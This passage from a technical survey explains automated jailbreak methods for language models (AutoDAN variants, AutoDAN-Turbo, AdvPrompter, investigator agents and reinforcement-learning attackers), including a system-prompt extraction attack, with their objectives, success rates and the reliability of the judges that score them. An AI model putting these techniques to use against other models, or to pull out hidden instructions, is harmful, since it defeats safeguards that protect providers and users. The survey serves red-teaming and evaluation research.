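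The version "without the seed" also started from a human-written prompt, which was of similar length and told the model to act as an assistant who answers every query. That is a simpler jailbreak idea than DAN. The 14 points therefore measure the advantage of an elaborate human prototype over a plain one, and the experiment can't show how the search would do without a prototype. In PAIR, removing the human-written examples from the attacker's instructions lowered the success rate by 17 points, so the two methods depend on earlier jailbreaks to a similar degree, though the experiments had different targets and judges.

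The evidence for the word search is weaker. The 4.6-point difference it made on Llama-2 is about one and a half standard errors, if we treat the two success rates as coming from independent samples of 520 requests each. On Vicuna and Guanaco, it changed the success rate by less than half a point.

### Weaker results in other people's hands

Llama-2 did much better against the genetic AutoDAN on HarmBench. In the benchmark's results, which Liu, Li and colleagues reprint, AutoDAN succeeds on 66.0% of requests to Vicuna-7B but only 0.5% to Llama-2-7B. On Llama-2, sending the bare request works 0.8% of the time and GCG succeeds 32.5% of the time. The system prompt, the instructions a developer places before the user's message, is a more likely cause than HarmBench's harder requests or its use of a trained classifier as judge, since those apply to GCG too. The inventors had tested Llama-2 without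 a system prompt, and say that their genetic search does badly when Llama-2 has a robust one. They compare the problem to a vanishing gradient, because small changes to a prompt no longer give useful information about how to improve it.

The method can even make requests less likely to succeed. In *CRaFT*, Kim, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran AutoDAN from HarmBench's code as a baseline against Gemma-3-1B, a small open model from Google. It succeeded on an average of 3.8% of requests across four benchmarks, compared with 6.7% for the same requests with no attack, and it scored below the unmodified requests on all four. One possible reason is that developers now train models on DAN-style prompts, so the wording of the seed makes a refusal more likely, but the experiment wasn't designed to test this.

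The comparison in *FORGEDAN* is consistent with this for two of its four targets. Like the genetic AutoDAN, which it succeeds, ForgeDAN evolves a seed prompt, but it evaluates candidates by the text the target produces and doesn't need output probabilities. Cheng and colleagues tested it on AdvBench against three open models and a specialised model they call TranSpec-13B.

| Target | Fixed DAN prompts | Genetic AutoDAN | PAIR | ForgeDAN |
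|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.4% | 16.5% | 35.0% | 58.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 23.7% | 11.4% | 8.3% | 98.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.6% | 26.5% | 40.6% | 87.5% |
| TranSpec-13B | 41.0% | 44.6% | 46.9% | 55.0% |

There are reasons to doubt Cheng and colleagues' AutoDAN baseline. It did worse than fixed DAN prompts on Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5, which would mean that evolution had made the prompts less effective. They treat AutoDAN as black-box and attacked DeepSeek-V3 through its public interface, so their version may not match the original, whose fitness score needs the target model's probabilities. When they reused AutoDAN's prompts for Qwen2.5 on different requests, the success rate rose from 26.5% to 62.9%, although prompts should work best on the requests for which the search selected them.

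ForgeDAN's own figures may be too high, because the same classifiers decided when to end the search and whether it had succeeded, but its ablations are still informative. When Cheng and colleagues restored AutoDAN's fitness score, success on Gemma-2 fell from 98.3% to 5.8%, and when they restored keyword matching as the test of success, it fell from 87.5% to 1.9% on Qwen2.5. But limiting the search to synonym replacement left success between 56% and 98% on the four targets. The quality of the feedback seems to matter far more than the variety of the rewording, which is consistent with the sharp drop in TAP's success when it had a poor evaluator.

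### Writing a suffix from left to right

Zhu and colleagues wanted to produce readable prompts without starting from a prompt written by a person. Their AutoDAN uses gradients to find a suffix, as GCG does, but it writes the suffix from left to right, like a language model writing ordinary text, and doesn't change a token once it is chosen. GCG changes tokens anywhere in a suffix of fixed length, which makes fluent text hard to find because changing an early word can make everything after it stop making sense.

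Each new token has to serve two objectives. The attack objective is the log-probability of the desired opening if the token is added, and the readability objective is the log-probability of the token itself, given the text so far. Calculating the attack objective exactly for every token in a vocabulary of tens of thousands would take too long, so the method chooses in two stages:

1. It uses the gradient to estimate how much each token in the vocabulary would help the attack, adds this estimate, with a weight, to the token's log-probability, and keeps the 512 tokens with the highest totals.
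2. It runs the target with each of these candidates and calculates the exact score

$$w \log p(y^* \mid x, s, t) + \log p(t \mid x, s),$$

where x is the request, s the suffix so far, t the candidate token and w the weight on the attack. It then samples a token, favouring those with high scores.

The method repeats the two stages at the same position until the top choice recurs, usually after about four steps, and then moves on to the next position. Both stages have to account for readability, because if the gradient alone picked the 512 candidates, none of them might be readable, and the second stage can only choose from those candidates. A version of GCG that penalises improbable text only in its final choice lacks this first-stage check.

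The sum also lets the attack influence the text mostly where several words would read naturally. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. It is high after "The story takes place in a", where many words would fit, and low after "Once upon a", where nearly everyone would write "time". Suppose that after the first phrase "village" has a probability of 0.05 and "hotel" 0.03, which gives log-probabilities of −3.0 and −3.5. If "hotel" helps the attack enough to earn 2 extra points, its total rises to −1.5 and it scores higher than "village". After "Once upon a", "time" might have a log-probability of −0.02 and "hotel" −9.2, so the same 2 points would raise "hotel" only to −7.2. The method therefore needs no separate rule for when to put grammar ahead of the attack.

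### Results without a human seed

In the main experiment, Zhu and colleagues optimised one suffix on 25 AdvBench requests and tested it on the next 25. They also tried optimising a suffix on a single request. The figures are averages of five runs, scored by a keyword judge.

| Target | No attack | GCG, from 25 requests | AutoDAN, from 25 requests | GCG, from one request | AutoDAN, from one request |
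|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 4.0% | 96.4% | 88.0% | 44.0% | 77.6% |
| Guanaco-7B | 28.0% | 96.0% | 89.3% | 57.6% | 69.3% |
| Pythia-12B | 84.0% | 100.0% | 95.5% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

With 25 requests to learn from, AutoDAN scored between four and nine points lower than GCG because its suffixes had to be readable. With a single request, AutoDAN's suffixes worked on new requests more often than GCG's when tested on Vicuna and Guanaco, apparently because fluent text is less likely to depend on details peculiar to one request. Pythia answered most requests without any attack, so its results are weak evidence of how well either method works.

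Suffixes from Vicuna also transferred to the GPT models that Microsoft hosted on Azure. They got past GPT-3.5's refusals 66.1% of the time and GPT-4's 29.4%, compared with 16.7% and 0% for GCG. Azure's filter on answers lowered AutoDAN's figures to 58.9% and 28.9%. The GPT-4 result is probably too high. In a separate test of judges, which used different suffixes, Zhu and colleagues labelled 200 of GPT-4's answers themselves and classed 10.5% as jailbreaks, while the keyword rule gave 23.5%.

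The AutoDAN of Zhu and colleagues needs no human seed in the sense that its suffix starts empty. Zhu and colleagues point out that the output still contained familiar tricks, such as fictional settings, requests for an answer in another language or in code, and very detailed instructions about format. They connect these with the two explanations that Wei and colleagues gave for jailbreaks, mismatched generalization and competing objectives. But the readability objective favors text to which the target model assigns high probability, and the target learned those probabilities from human writing. The ChatGPT conversations used to train Vicuna may even have included jailbreak attempts. The method therefore shows that an attacker doesn't have to supply a jailbreak, but not whether the model rediscovered these tricks or reproduced them from its training data.

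A different task gives better evidence that the method doesn't need a prototype. Zhu and colleagues changed the desired opening so that the target would begin by repeating its system prompt, which included an instruction to keep it secret. There was no request to add a suffix to, so the method wrote the whole prompt from scratch. Prompts optimised on 25 system prompts exposed 95.6% of 25 new ones on Vicuna-7B and 77.8% on Vicuna-13B. Simply asking for the earlier instructions worked 2% of the time.

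Llama-2 was again much harder. With the usual weight on the attack objective, suffixes optimised on one request succeeded on 11.3% of new requests, about the same as GCG's 11.7%. Raising the weight by 50% increased this to 35.0%, but made the suffixes much less readable, with an average perplexity of 769 compared with 12 on Vicuna. Optimising on several requests gave worse results than optimising on one. Zhu and colleagues couldn't explain this and thought a fault in their code might be the cause. They concede that genetic methods can jailbreak Llama-2 with readable prompts and theirs can't, but argue that those methods need hand-written jailbreaks to do so.

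### AutoDAN-Turbo: a library of strategies

PAIR carries nothing over from one request to the next. Liu, Li and colleagues designed AutoDAN-Turbo to keep the methods that work. It has the same basic loop as PAIR, but the judge scores answers from 1 to 10, and an extra model, the summariser, turns successful changes into reusable strategies. AutoDAN-Turbo doesn't use genetic search, a seed prompt or output probabilities.

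AutoDAN-Turbo starts building its library during a warm-up on 50 requests, when it has no strategies to draw on. It records every prompt, answer and score, then picks pairs of records at random. If the second prompt in a pair scored higher than the first, the summariser identifies what the second did differently and gives the change a name, a short definition and an example. AutoDAN-Turbo defines a strategy as any addition to the text that raises the score. The summariser also receives the existing entries so that it doesn't store the same idea twice.

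AutoDAN-Turbo stores each strategy in its library under the answer that the target gave before the strategy improved the score. A text-embedding model converts that answer into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for answers that have similar meanings. When a new attempt fails, AutoDAN-Turbo finds stored answers similar to the latest one and, from the strategies filed under them, picks those that raised the score most.

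Suppose the bookshop assistant declines to name the murderer and offers to summarise the opening chapters. AutoDAN-Turbo might find a similar reply in its library, from an earlier request where the next prompt, about a teacher explaining clues to a class, raised the score by six points. It would then give that strategy to the attacker. If the best matches had raised scores by only two to five points, the attacker would receive several strategies and could combine them. If none had raised the score by even two points, the attacker would receive them as strategies to avoid. The first prompt for any request gets no strategy, because the target hasn't yet given a reply to look up.

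After the warm-up, the method goes through HarmBench's 400 text requests five times and adds new strategies as it finds them. It makes up to 150 attempts at each request per pass, moving on early if one scores above 8.5. Building the library could therefore take up to 7,500 target calls in the warm-up and 300,000 in the later stage. Liu, Li and colleagues name the computation required as the method's main limitation and suggest loading a finished library instead. With a finished library, successful attacks took fewer than seven target calls on average.

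For the final test, they froze the library and attacked the 400 requests again. The comparison included Rainbow Teaming, an earlier method that relies on eight strategies chosen by people. The AutoDAN-Turbo figures below are for the version with Llama-3-70B as attacker and summariser.

| Target | PAIR | TAP | Rainbow Teaming | AutoDAN-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 13.8% | 8.3% | 19.8% | 34.3% |
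| Llama-3-70B | 21.5% | 24.4% | 24.4% | 67.2% |
| Gemini Pro | 43.0% | 57.4% | 59.3% | 64.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 31.6% | 35.8% | 51.7% | 88.5% |
| Average of eight targets | 22.8% | 26.0% | 33.1% | 57.7% |

AutoDAN-Turbo built its library on the same requests it was tested on, which would normally make its results suspect. Liu, Li and colleagues gave the other methods the same total number of attempts, and they also tested the library on requests from other datasets, where success fell by less than four points. So the strategies don't seem to be tied to particular requests. However, the answers were often of limited use. On StrongREJECT's scale from 0 to 1, AutoDAN-Turbo averaged 0.25, about twice Rainbow Teaming's 0.13 but low for an attack with a success rate of 57.7%. With the smaller Gemma-7B as the attacker, it succeeded on 3.0% of requests to Claude 2 and 1.6% to Claude 2.1, compared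 with 2.0% for plain requests to either model.

A library built with one model can also be used by others. One built with Llama-2-7B contained only 21 strategies, but when Llama-3-70B used it against Gemini Pro, without adding any more, the attacks succeeded on 64.4% of requests. Against Llama-2-7B, attacks using the same library succeeded on 28% to 34%, depending on the attacker. A good library therefore helps most against targets that were already fairly easy to jailbreak. *AutoDAN-Reasoning* (2025) takes a finished library and uses more computation per attack, trying several prompts or combinations of strategies and choosing the best.

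Liu, Li and colleagues say that AutoDAN-Turbo finds its strategies without human help, but they also tested adding seven jailbreak strategies from published papers to its library, either at the start or after the method had stopped finding new ones. Adding them late helped more, probably because the attacker could combine them with the strategies already there. With Llama-3-70B as the attacker, the success rate rose from 34.3% to 39.4% on Llama-2-7B and from 88.5% to 93.4% on GPT-4 Turbo.

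With Gemma-7B as the attacker, the reported gain on GPT-4 Turbo was larger, from 73.8% to 81.9%. But the main results list 83.8% for the same attacker and target without human strategies. If that figure is correct, adding them didn't help. The other results suggest that published human strategies add about five points for a method that has already built its own strategy library.

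## AdvPrompter: an attacker model that is trained

AdvPrompter stores what it has learned from earlier requests in the attacker model's weights, whereas AutoDAN-Turbo stores it as written strategies. Paulus and colleagues at Meta trained a language model to read any forbidden request and continue it with a short, readable suffix. Training involves a lot of searching, but the trained attacker can handle a new request without any, because it only has to continue the text.

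AdvPrompter uses amortised optimisation, which means doing much of the computation up front so that later uses can share the result. GCG, PAIR and the genetic AutoDAN normally treat each request as a fresh problem. In slides for a talk, Paulus and colleagues list three drawbacks of this approach. Each search can take a long time, the searches solve much the same problem repeatedly, and nothing found in one search helps the next. The universal suffixes that GCG can produce are a crude remedy, since one search serves every request but the added text is always the same. AdvPrompter's suffix depends on the request. For the bookshop assistant, it might add "for a lesson on how the clues fit together" to a question about the murderer, and something different to a question about a customer's order.

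### The objective

A good suffix has to make the target likely to agree, and it has to read naturally after the request. With x for the request, s for the suffix and y* for the desired opening of the answer, Paulus and colleagues minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(x, s, y^*) = \ell_{\text{attack}}(y^* \mid x, s) + \lambda\, \ell_{\text{read}}(s \mid x),$$

where λ sets how much readability counts against success. The two losses are

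$$\ell_{\text{attack}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{|y^*|} \frac{1}{t} \log p_T(y^*_t \mid x, s, y^*_{<t}), \qquad \ell_{\text{read}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{|s|} \log p_B(s_t \mid x, s_{<t}).$$

Here p_T is the probability that the target assigns to each token of the desired opening, given the request, the suffix and the tokens before it. The readability loss uses probabilities p_B from a separate base model with no chat or safety training. This loss is low when the base model assigns a high probability to the suffix as a continuation of the request.

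The attack loss is the same as GCG's, except that it weights the t-th token of the opening by 1/t, so the first token has full weight, the second a half and the third a third. Suppose the desired opening has four tokens, "Sure", "the", "murderer" and "is". After suffix A, the bookshop assistant gives each of them a probability of 0.2. After suffix B, it gives "Sure" a probability of only 0.01, but gives each later token a probability of 0.8 once "Sure" is in place. Without the weights, the loss is 6.44 for A and 5.27 for B, so a search would select B. With them, the losses are 3.35 and 4.85, so it would select A, which is the more useful suffix. After B, the assistant almost always starts with something other than "Sure", most likely a refusal. After A, it starts with agreement one time in five, and the exact wording that follows hardly matters.

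The attacker has weights θ and writes the suffix s_θ(x) when given the request x. Training looks for the weights that minimise the total loss over all the training requests:

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{(x,\,y^*)} \mathcal{L}\big(x, s_\theta(x), y^*\big).$$

Finding a universal suffix is the same problem with one fixed s in place of s_θ(x). The attacker model doesn't need y* as input, because a simple rule turns any request into the desired opening of the response.

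Like GCG's objective, this one rewards the start of an answer, even though a target can agree at first and then provide nothing useful. Paulus and colleagues write in the slides that a hard-coded opening "can only go so far", and suggest using a language model as a judge to score answers, or searching for better openings as well.

### Searching and fine-tuning in turns

The attacker begins as a copy of the base model, so it writes fluent text from the start but has no idea what makes a target comply. Training then alternates between two steps:

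1. For each request, a search looks for a better suffix than the attacker would write unaided. The attacker proposes 48 possible next tokens. The target calculates how probable the desired opening would be after each one, and the search keeps four promising partial suffixes, drawn at random with a preference for low loss. It extends all four in the same way, one token at a time, up to 30 tokens, and returns the best suffix it has found.
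2. The attacker is fine-tuned on a store of these suffixes, which gives priority to those that jailbroke the target and those with the lowest loss. It becomes more likely to write such suffixes itself.

Beam search keeps several partial texts at once. This helps because the token that looks best now can leave no good options a few words later. Paulus and colleagues found much better suffixes with beam search than by always taking the best single token.

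Each step helps the other. At first the attacker's proposals are little more than plausible English, and the search returns worse suffixes than the gradient-guided AutoDAN. As the attacker improves, more of its 48 proposals are worth testing, and late in training the search matches or beats AutoDAN while testing far fewer candidates for each token. Because the attacker itself proposed every token in the suffix, it can learn to reproduce the suffix with only small changes to its behavior.

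This process uses no hand-written jailbreaks, and Paulus and colleagues say that the suffixes come to resemble human-written ones without human guidance. But the base model learned what natural text looks like from human writing, so the caveat about the gradient-guided AutoDAN applies here too.

### Probabilities without gradients

GCG and the gradient-guided AutoDAN use the target's gradients to choose a few hundred tokens, out of tens of thousands, to test exactly. AdvPrompter uses the attacker's predictions to make this shortlist, so its search doesn't need gradients. The exact test still requires the probability the target assigns to the desired opening, so AdvPrompter, like the genetic AutoDAN, couldn't rank its candidates from refusals alone.

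Training therefore takes grey-box access, which many commercial services don't offer. Using the trained attacker takes only the ability to send text.

Paulus and colleagues conclude that gradients aren't crucial for finding readable jailbreaks. A gradient predicts the effect of a very small change, but replacing one word with another is not a small change. Requiring natural text also rules out most of the tokens a gradient might favour. The conclusion is reasonable for readable suffixes, where the search space is already narrow, but it gives little reason to think gradients are unimportant for GCG's unreadable ones.

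The method also avoids using gradients to lower the loss of the attacker's suffixes directly. That would be the obvious way to train the attacker, but it is difficult because tokens are discrete. It also tends to be unstable, because changing the attacker's weights alters the first words of the suffix, and so the context for all the later words. Paulus and colleagues compare it to controlling a jointed robot arm, which is hard if every joint has to react to the movements of the joints before it, but trivial if the correct angle of each joint is known. Fine-tuning on a finished suffix corresponds to knowing the angles, since the attacker learns to predict each word given the correct words before it, as language models ordinarily do.

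### The failed attempt at reinforcement learning

Paulus and colleagues also tried training the attacker with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that developers use to train chatbots on human preferences. The attacker writes a suffix, receives a reward that depends on the attack loss, and becomes more likely to write suffixes like those that earned a high reward. On the full set of training requests, the loss fell far less than it did with the alternating method, and the success rate didn't improve. With one request and Vicuna-7B as the target, the reward rose and the attacker found a working suffix, so the code seems to have been sound.

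They offer two explanations but tested neither. The first is that the attacker chooses among some 32,000 tokens at every step, whereas earlier work that applied such methods to prompts had restricted the choice to between 50 and 200. The second is that successes are rare, while a chatbot in ordinary preference training already gives mostly decent answers and only has to learn which are better. This second explanation needs some qualification because the reward came from the loss, which changes gradually, so even a failed suffix provided some information.

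The timing of the scoring may matter as much. PPO scored the suffix only once it was complete, while the beam search scores each token as it is added, which makes it much easier to tell which word helped. Reinforcement learning had worked for Perez and colleagues' question-writer, but any offensive reply counted as a success there, so even the untrained model received some rewards. PPO's failure here is specific to a set-up in which an untrained attacker chooses single words, and later researchers got reinforcement learning to work by changing that set-up.

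### Results on unseen requests

Paulus and colleagues split AdvBench's 520 requests into 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% (104 requests) for testing. The attacker was the base version of Llama-2-7B, without chat training. They trained a separate attacker for each of six open targets, which took less than a day on two graphics cards. A trained attacker wrote a suffix in a second or two (they claim a speed-up of about 800 times). The table gives the share of test requests on which at least one of ten attempts succeeded, followed by the share for a single attempt. All figures are averages of three training runs and come from a keyword judge; a stricter judge gave lower figures. GCG and AutoDAN (here the gradient-guided method) used universal suffixes found on the training requests.

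| Target | AdvPrompter | AdvPrompter, warm start | GCG | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 87.5% / 33.4% | 85.6% / 35.6% | 82.7% / 36.7% | 84.9% / 63.2% |
| Vicuna-13B | 67.5% / 19.5% | 74.7% / 23.1% | 81.2% / 29.4% | 78.4% / 23.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 7.7% / 1.0% | 46.1% / 12.5% | 2.1% / 1.0% | 2.1% / 1.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 96.1% / 54.3% | 95.9% / 58.7% | 99.0% / 46.2% | 86.5% / 51.9% |
| Falcon-7B | 98.1% / 78.8% | 98.3% / 79.1% | 90.2% / 58.5% | 90.3% / 60.8% |
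| Pythia-12B | 100% / 80.3% | 100% / 84.6% | 100% / 96.8% | 100% / 96.4% |

AdvPrompter clearly learned something general, since it succeeded on requests it had never seen. The evidence that it was the strongest attack is weaker. With 104 requests, the standard error of a rate near 85% is over three points, so the three methods are effectively tied on Vicuna-7B at ten attempts. GCG did better on Vicuna-13B. Paulus and colleagues claimed state-of-the-art results on AdvBench in their April 2024 preprint. In the 2025 version, published at a machine-learning conference with added experiments on HarmBench, they call the results "highly competitive", which fits the table better.

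Llama-2 was again hard to attack. With ordinary training, the attacker succeeded on about 8% of the 104 requests within ten attempts and about 1% in a single attempt. Paulus and colleagues got better results with a warm start. They first ran the search against Vicuna-13B for every training request, fine-tuned the attacker on the suffixes it found, and then trained against Llama-2. Success rose to 46.1% within ten attempts and 12.5% in one. The warm start made little difference on Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B. This is probably because a search guided by an untrained attacker already finds plenty of suffixes that work on weaker targets, but finds almost none for Llama-2, which leaves the attacker few good examples to learn from.

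A prompt optimised for one request is still much more likely to work than a single prompt from AdvPrompter. On the training requests, GCG's individually optimised suffixes succeeded 99.1% of the time on Vicuna-7B, compared with 56.7% for one attempt by AdvPrompter. On requests outside the training set, AdvPrompter's single-attempt success rate on Vicuna-7B fell to 33.4%, while its ten-attempt rate fell only from 93.3% to 87.5%.

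An attacker who still has access to the target's probabilities can combine AdvPrompter with AutoDAN. Paulus and colleagues replaced AutoDAN's gradient-based shortlist with AdvPrompter's proposals and ran a new search for each request. On Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, the combination succeeded about as often as AutoDAN or more often, and ran much faster.

### One attempt and ten

On Vicuna-7B, a single suffix worked on 33.4% of requests, and at least one of ten suffixes worked on 87.5%. If every attempt on every request had the same independent 33.4% chance of success, ten attempts would succeed 98% of the time. The observed rate is not far below that, so the attacker must have been fairly likely to write a working suffix for most of the requests. For the warm-started attacker on Llama-2, the same calculation predicts 74%, but the observed rate was 46.1%. Its successes were concentrated on a smaller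 group of requests, and many of the others would probably have withstood further attempts as well.

The ranking of the methods depends on the number of attempts. On Vicuna-7B, AutoDAN's success rate is 30 percentage points higher than AdvPrompter's with one attempt, but three points lower with ten. Paulus and colleagues consider the rate over several attempts more relevant in practice, because one success is enough to get the information and the trained attacker can write more suffixes with almost no extra computation. This reasoning holds for someone who can send prompts unnoticed, but less well where a provider watches for repeated forbidden requests and suspends accounts. The person also still has to read ten answers to find a useful one.

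Some of the gain from repeated attempts does not depend on training the attacker. When Paulus and colleagues used the Llama-2 base model as the attacker, without fine-tuning it, its success rate against Vicuna-7B also rose as they allowed more attempts. Almost any variety in the added text gives a weakly trained target more chances to comply. The trained attacker's success rate levelled off at around ten attempts. The variety comes from random sampling. Too little randomness makes the attacker repeat itself, and too much makes it stray from the suffixes it has learned.

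### Transfer to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Paulus and colleagues attacked models that return only text by training AdvPrompter against Vicuna-13B, then sending its prompts for the 104 validation requests to the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 and the June 2023 version of GPT-4. On both, AdvPrompter succeeded more often with one attempt than the universal suffixes that GCG and AutoDAN had found on Vicuna-13B, and its lead was considerably larger with ten. Llama-2 was the hardest target for transferred prompts too.

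This result is more impressive because AdvPrompter did worse than GCG on Vicuna-13B itself. Its suffixes seem to depend less on the peculiarities of the model that the attacker trained on. Paulus and colleagues credit the way each suffix adapts to its request and the variety among the ten suffixes. However, their transfer test compared AdvPrompter only with fixed suffixes. It didn't include PAIR or TAP, which attack the GPT models directly and learn from the answers.

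### Later versions of the idea

Several groups have since trained attackers in related ways. *ProAdvPrompter* (Di, 2025) reports success rates on AdvBench of 99.68% for Llama-2-7B and 97.12% for Llama-3-8B, with ten attempts per request, and describes these as about twice the earlier results. The method also filters the suffixes used for training. It places the request inside a fixed template, so not all of the improvement can be attributed to the learned suffix.

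*KDA* (2025) trains its attacker to imitate the prompts of several existing attacks, a procedure known as distillation, so the search for prompts happens before training begins. The attacker succeeded on 88.5% of HarmBench's standard requests to Llama-2-7B, 83.5% to Llama-2-13B, and 100% to the Vicuna, Qwen and Mistral models. The standard requests exclude those about copyrighted text and those that come with a page of context. Even so, 88.5% is far above the success rates of GCG and the genetic AutoDAN on Llama-2-7B in HarmBench's own results.

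AdvPrompter has also been used to rewrite nonsense suffixes as ordinary text. *Human-Readable Adversarial Prompts* (2024) describes training it to do this on suffixes that work against fourteen models.

### Investigator agents

Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, set a broader task. Their attacker, which they call an investigator, receives a description of some behaviour and writes a prompt that should make the target show it. The behaviour may be a harmful answer, but it may also be a false belief or a strange personality trait. Their objective resembles AdvPrompter's with one term added. For a desired answer y and a prompt P, they maximise

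$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_T(y \mid P)\big] + \beta_1 H(q_A) - \beta_2 H(q_A, p_T).$$

The first term is the log-probability that the target gives the desired answer. The last penalizes prompts to which the target assigns low probability, so it serves the same purpose as the readability loss. The middle term, which is new, is the entropy of the attacker's distribution of prompts, q_A, and rewards variety.

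A trained attacker needs a separate reward for variety because it otherwise tends to settle on one trick, as Perez and colleagues' question-writer did. Some of Li and colleagues' investigator models resorted to asking the target to repeat a given text. Li and colleagues therefore trained in rounds, penalising prompts that models from earlier rounds would have produced. The first-round model learned to ask for repetition, and later ones found other methods, such as opening the prompt with a list of topics from which the desired text followed naturally.

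The jailbreaking test used 50 AdvBench requests, with Llama-3.1-8B as both the attacker and the target. Li and colleagues drew 25 prompts per request and counted only the best one. An investigator trained only to guess which prompt might have led to a given answer succeeded on 42% of requests. A round of training on what worked raised this to 98%. Three further rounds, each pushed towards new strategies, reached between 80% and 88% individually. Combining all the rounds gave 98% again, with an entropy of 2.08 compared with 0.30 for the first round alone. The headline figure of 100%, one request more than 98%, also comes from an investigator that had only the first round of training on what worked. The judge was the GPT-4 grader from the PAIR paper, which Li and colleagues say produces some false positives.

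They then sent the prompts to other models and repeated the experiment with one change. The investigator normally starts by learning from real people's conversations with chatbots, some of which may contain jailbreaks. This time, it started from entirely machine-generated conversations.

| Target | Start from real conversations | Start from synthetic conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (used in training) | 100% | 100% |
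| Llama-3.3-70B | 98% | 88% |
| GPT-4o, prompt sent as system message | 28% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, prompt sent as user message | 16% | 8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26% | 0% |

Transfer within the Llama family was almost complete. Only about a quarter of the prompts carried over to the best closed models of the time, and most of that transfer disappeared without the real conversations. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the count fell from 13 requests to none, too large a drop to put down to chance. Plausibly, the investigator had learned human jailbreaks from its training data, and these were what transferred. Even before it received any reward, it wrote role-play prompts much like the ones people share online. But synthetic conversations are also more uniform than real ones, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. Either way, reward training alone was enough to defeat the model the investigator trained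 against, but reaching other models depended on human writing.

The same approach worked on behaviours that safety training doesn't address directly. Li and colleagues tried to elicit answers that endorse common misconceptions and succeeded on 85% of them. They also tried to elicit signs of disordered personality traits taken from a psychiatric manual and succeeded on 81%. This may be the more valuable use for developers, since nobody has to write a list of prompts for each kind of failure. But performance dropped sharply when reward training continued for too long, and later rounds of searching for new strategies brought little improvement.

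### Reinforcement learning in 2025 and 2026

Paulus and colleagues' attempt to use PPO failed, but the difficulties they met have turned out to be avoidable. *Jailbreak-R1* (2025) trains an attacker by reinforcement learning after a warm-up phase, and the attacker's success rate and efficiency both rise steadily during training. A version without the warm-up also learned to attack, but its prompts were less varied. This fits AdvPrompter's results on Llama-2, where a good starting point mattered most.

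In *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026), the trained part of the attack picks from a short list of ways to rewrite a prompt, and a separate language model does the writing. This is far easier to learn than choosing among 32,000 tokens, but it limits the attack to operations that somebody thought of in advance. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-RT*, object to fixed templates for a similar reason. They use reinforcement learning to explore whole strategies, which they expect to cope better with changing defences.

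The newer attackers can also learn from less information. AdvPrompter needs the target's probabilities during training, but reinforcement learning needs only a reward, which a judge can assign from the target's answer alone. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) gives this as the main attraction of reinforcement learning against black-box systems. Its attacker, like PAIR's, receives the target's answer and a score before trying again. Training on the outcomes also updates the attacker's weights, so it can adapt to a particular defence.

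*RL-ATTACK* (2026) avoids even the calls to the target by training its attacker against a cheaper safety classifier, which labels prompts as safe or unsafe. The hypothesis is that prompts the classifier labels safe will also get past the target. But a prompt may be labeled safe because it no longer asks for anything dangerous. TAP was designed to catch such off-topic prompts.

*David vs. Goliath* (2026) trains an ordinary open-weight model to attack a tool-using agent purely by interacting with it. The paper describes the attack as verifiable. If success is an action the agent takes, a program can check for it, which removes much of the uncertainty about judges.

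Trained attackers often succeed, but *A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs* (Mohammedalamen, Roice and colleagues, 2026) describes the understanding of why as incomplete, and studies the method's components separately. One basic uncertainty is how much training adds beyond making many attempts. *Red-TTT* (2026), whose attacker keeps learning during the attack, uses the right control for this, a frozen copy of the attacker with the same instructions and number of queries. AdvPrompter's untrained base model served as a similar control, but only on Vicuna-7B.

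There are also better attackers that need no training for the task. *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* tested reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, as attackers. They received written instructions, as PAIR's attacker does, and then planned and carried out their attacks without supervision. The overall success rate across all combinations of models was 97.14%. If a strong model will act as the attacker when asked, training may add little to the success rate. Training is still useful for small attackers that take little compute to run. Li and colleagues found that an investigator with only a billion parameters could learn to jailbreak Llama-3.1-8B.

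## Tests of the judges that count successes

The success rates of all these attacks depend on which answers the judge counts as successes. Several groups have compared judges' labels with human labels of the same answers and found errors large enough to change which attack looks best and which model looks safest.

### Four kinds of judge

The simplest judge checks a response for a list of refusal phrases and counts the attack as a success if it finds none. Paulus and colleagues found that it made two kinds of mistake when they used it on AdvPrompter. One target apologised and then gave the harmful help anyway, which the judge counted as a failed attack. In another case, the suffix turned a question about how to bully people into a request for examples that readers could learn to recognise. The target explained how to prevent bullying, and the judge counted a success because the answer contained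 no refusal. TAP's check for off-topic prompts is meant to catch this kind of change to the request.

A trained classifier, such as Llama Guard or the one that comes with HarmBench, has learned from labelled examples and may do badly on answers that don't resemble them. A prompted model's verdicts can vary a lot depending on which model is used and how its instructions are worded.

StrongREJECT uses a graded rubric that gives an answer written as a story or joke about 0.5 out of 1. Grading keeps information that a yes-or-no verdict loses, but researchers then have to choose how to turn the scores into a success rate. If every answer scored exactly 0.5, averaging the scores would give 50%, while counting only scores above 0.5 would give zero.

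### PAIR's test of six judges

Chao and colleagues tested six judges before choosing one for PAIR. They collected 100 pairs of prompts and answers, about half of them jailbreaks, and three expert annotators labelled each pair. The annotators' majority vote, with 95% agreement, served as the correct label. A false positive is a harmless answer that the judge counts as a jailbreak, and a false negative is a jailbreak that it misses. The last two columns of the table, calculated from these error rates, show the success rate each judge would report if the true rate were 10% or 80%.

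| Judge | Agreement with people | False positives | False negatives | Reported if truth is 10% | Reported if truth is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, prompted | 88% | 16% | 7% | 24% | 78% |
| Classifier from a 2023 competition | 81% | 11% | 30% | 17% | 58% |
| Refusal keywords | 80% | 23% | 16% | 29% | 72% |
| Llama Guard, classifier | 76% | 7% | 47% | 12% | 44% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, prompted | 74% | 7% | 51% | 11% | 41% |
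| BERT, small classifier | 66% | 4% | 74% | 6% | 22% |

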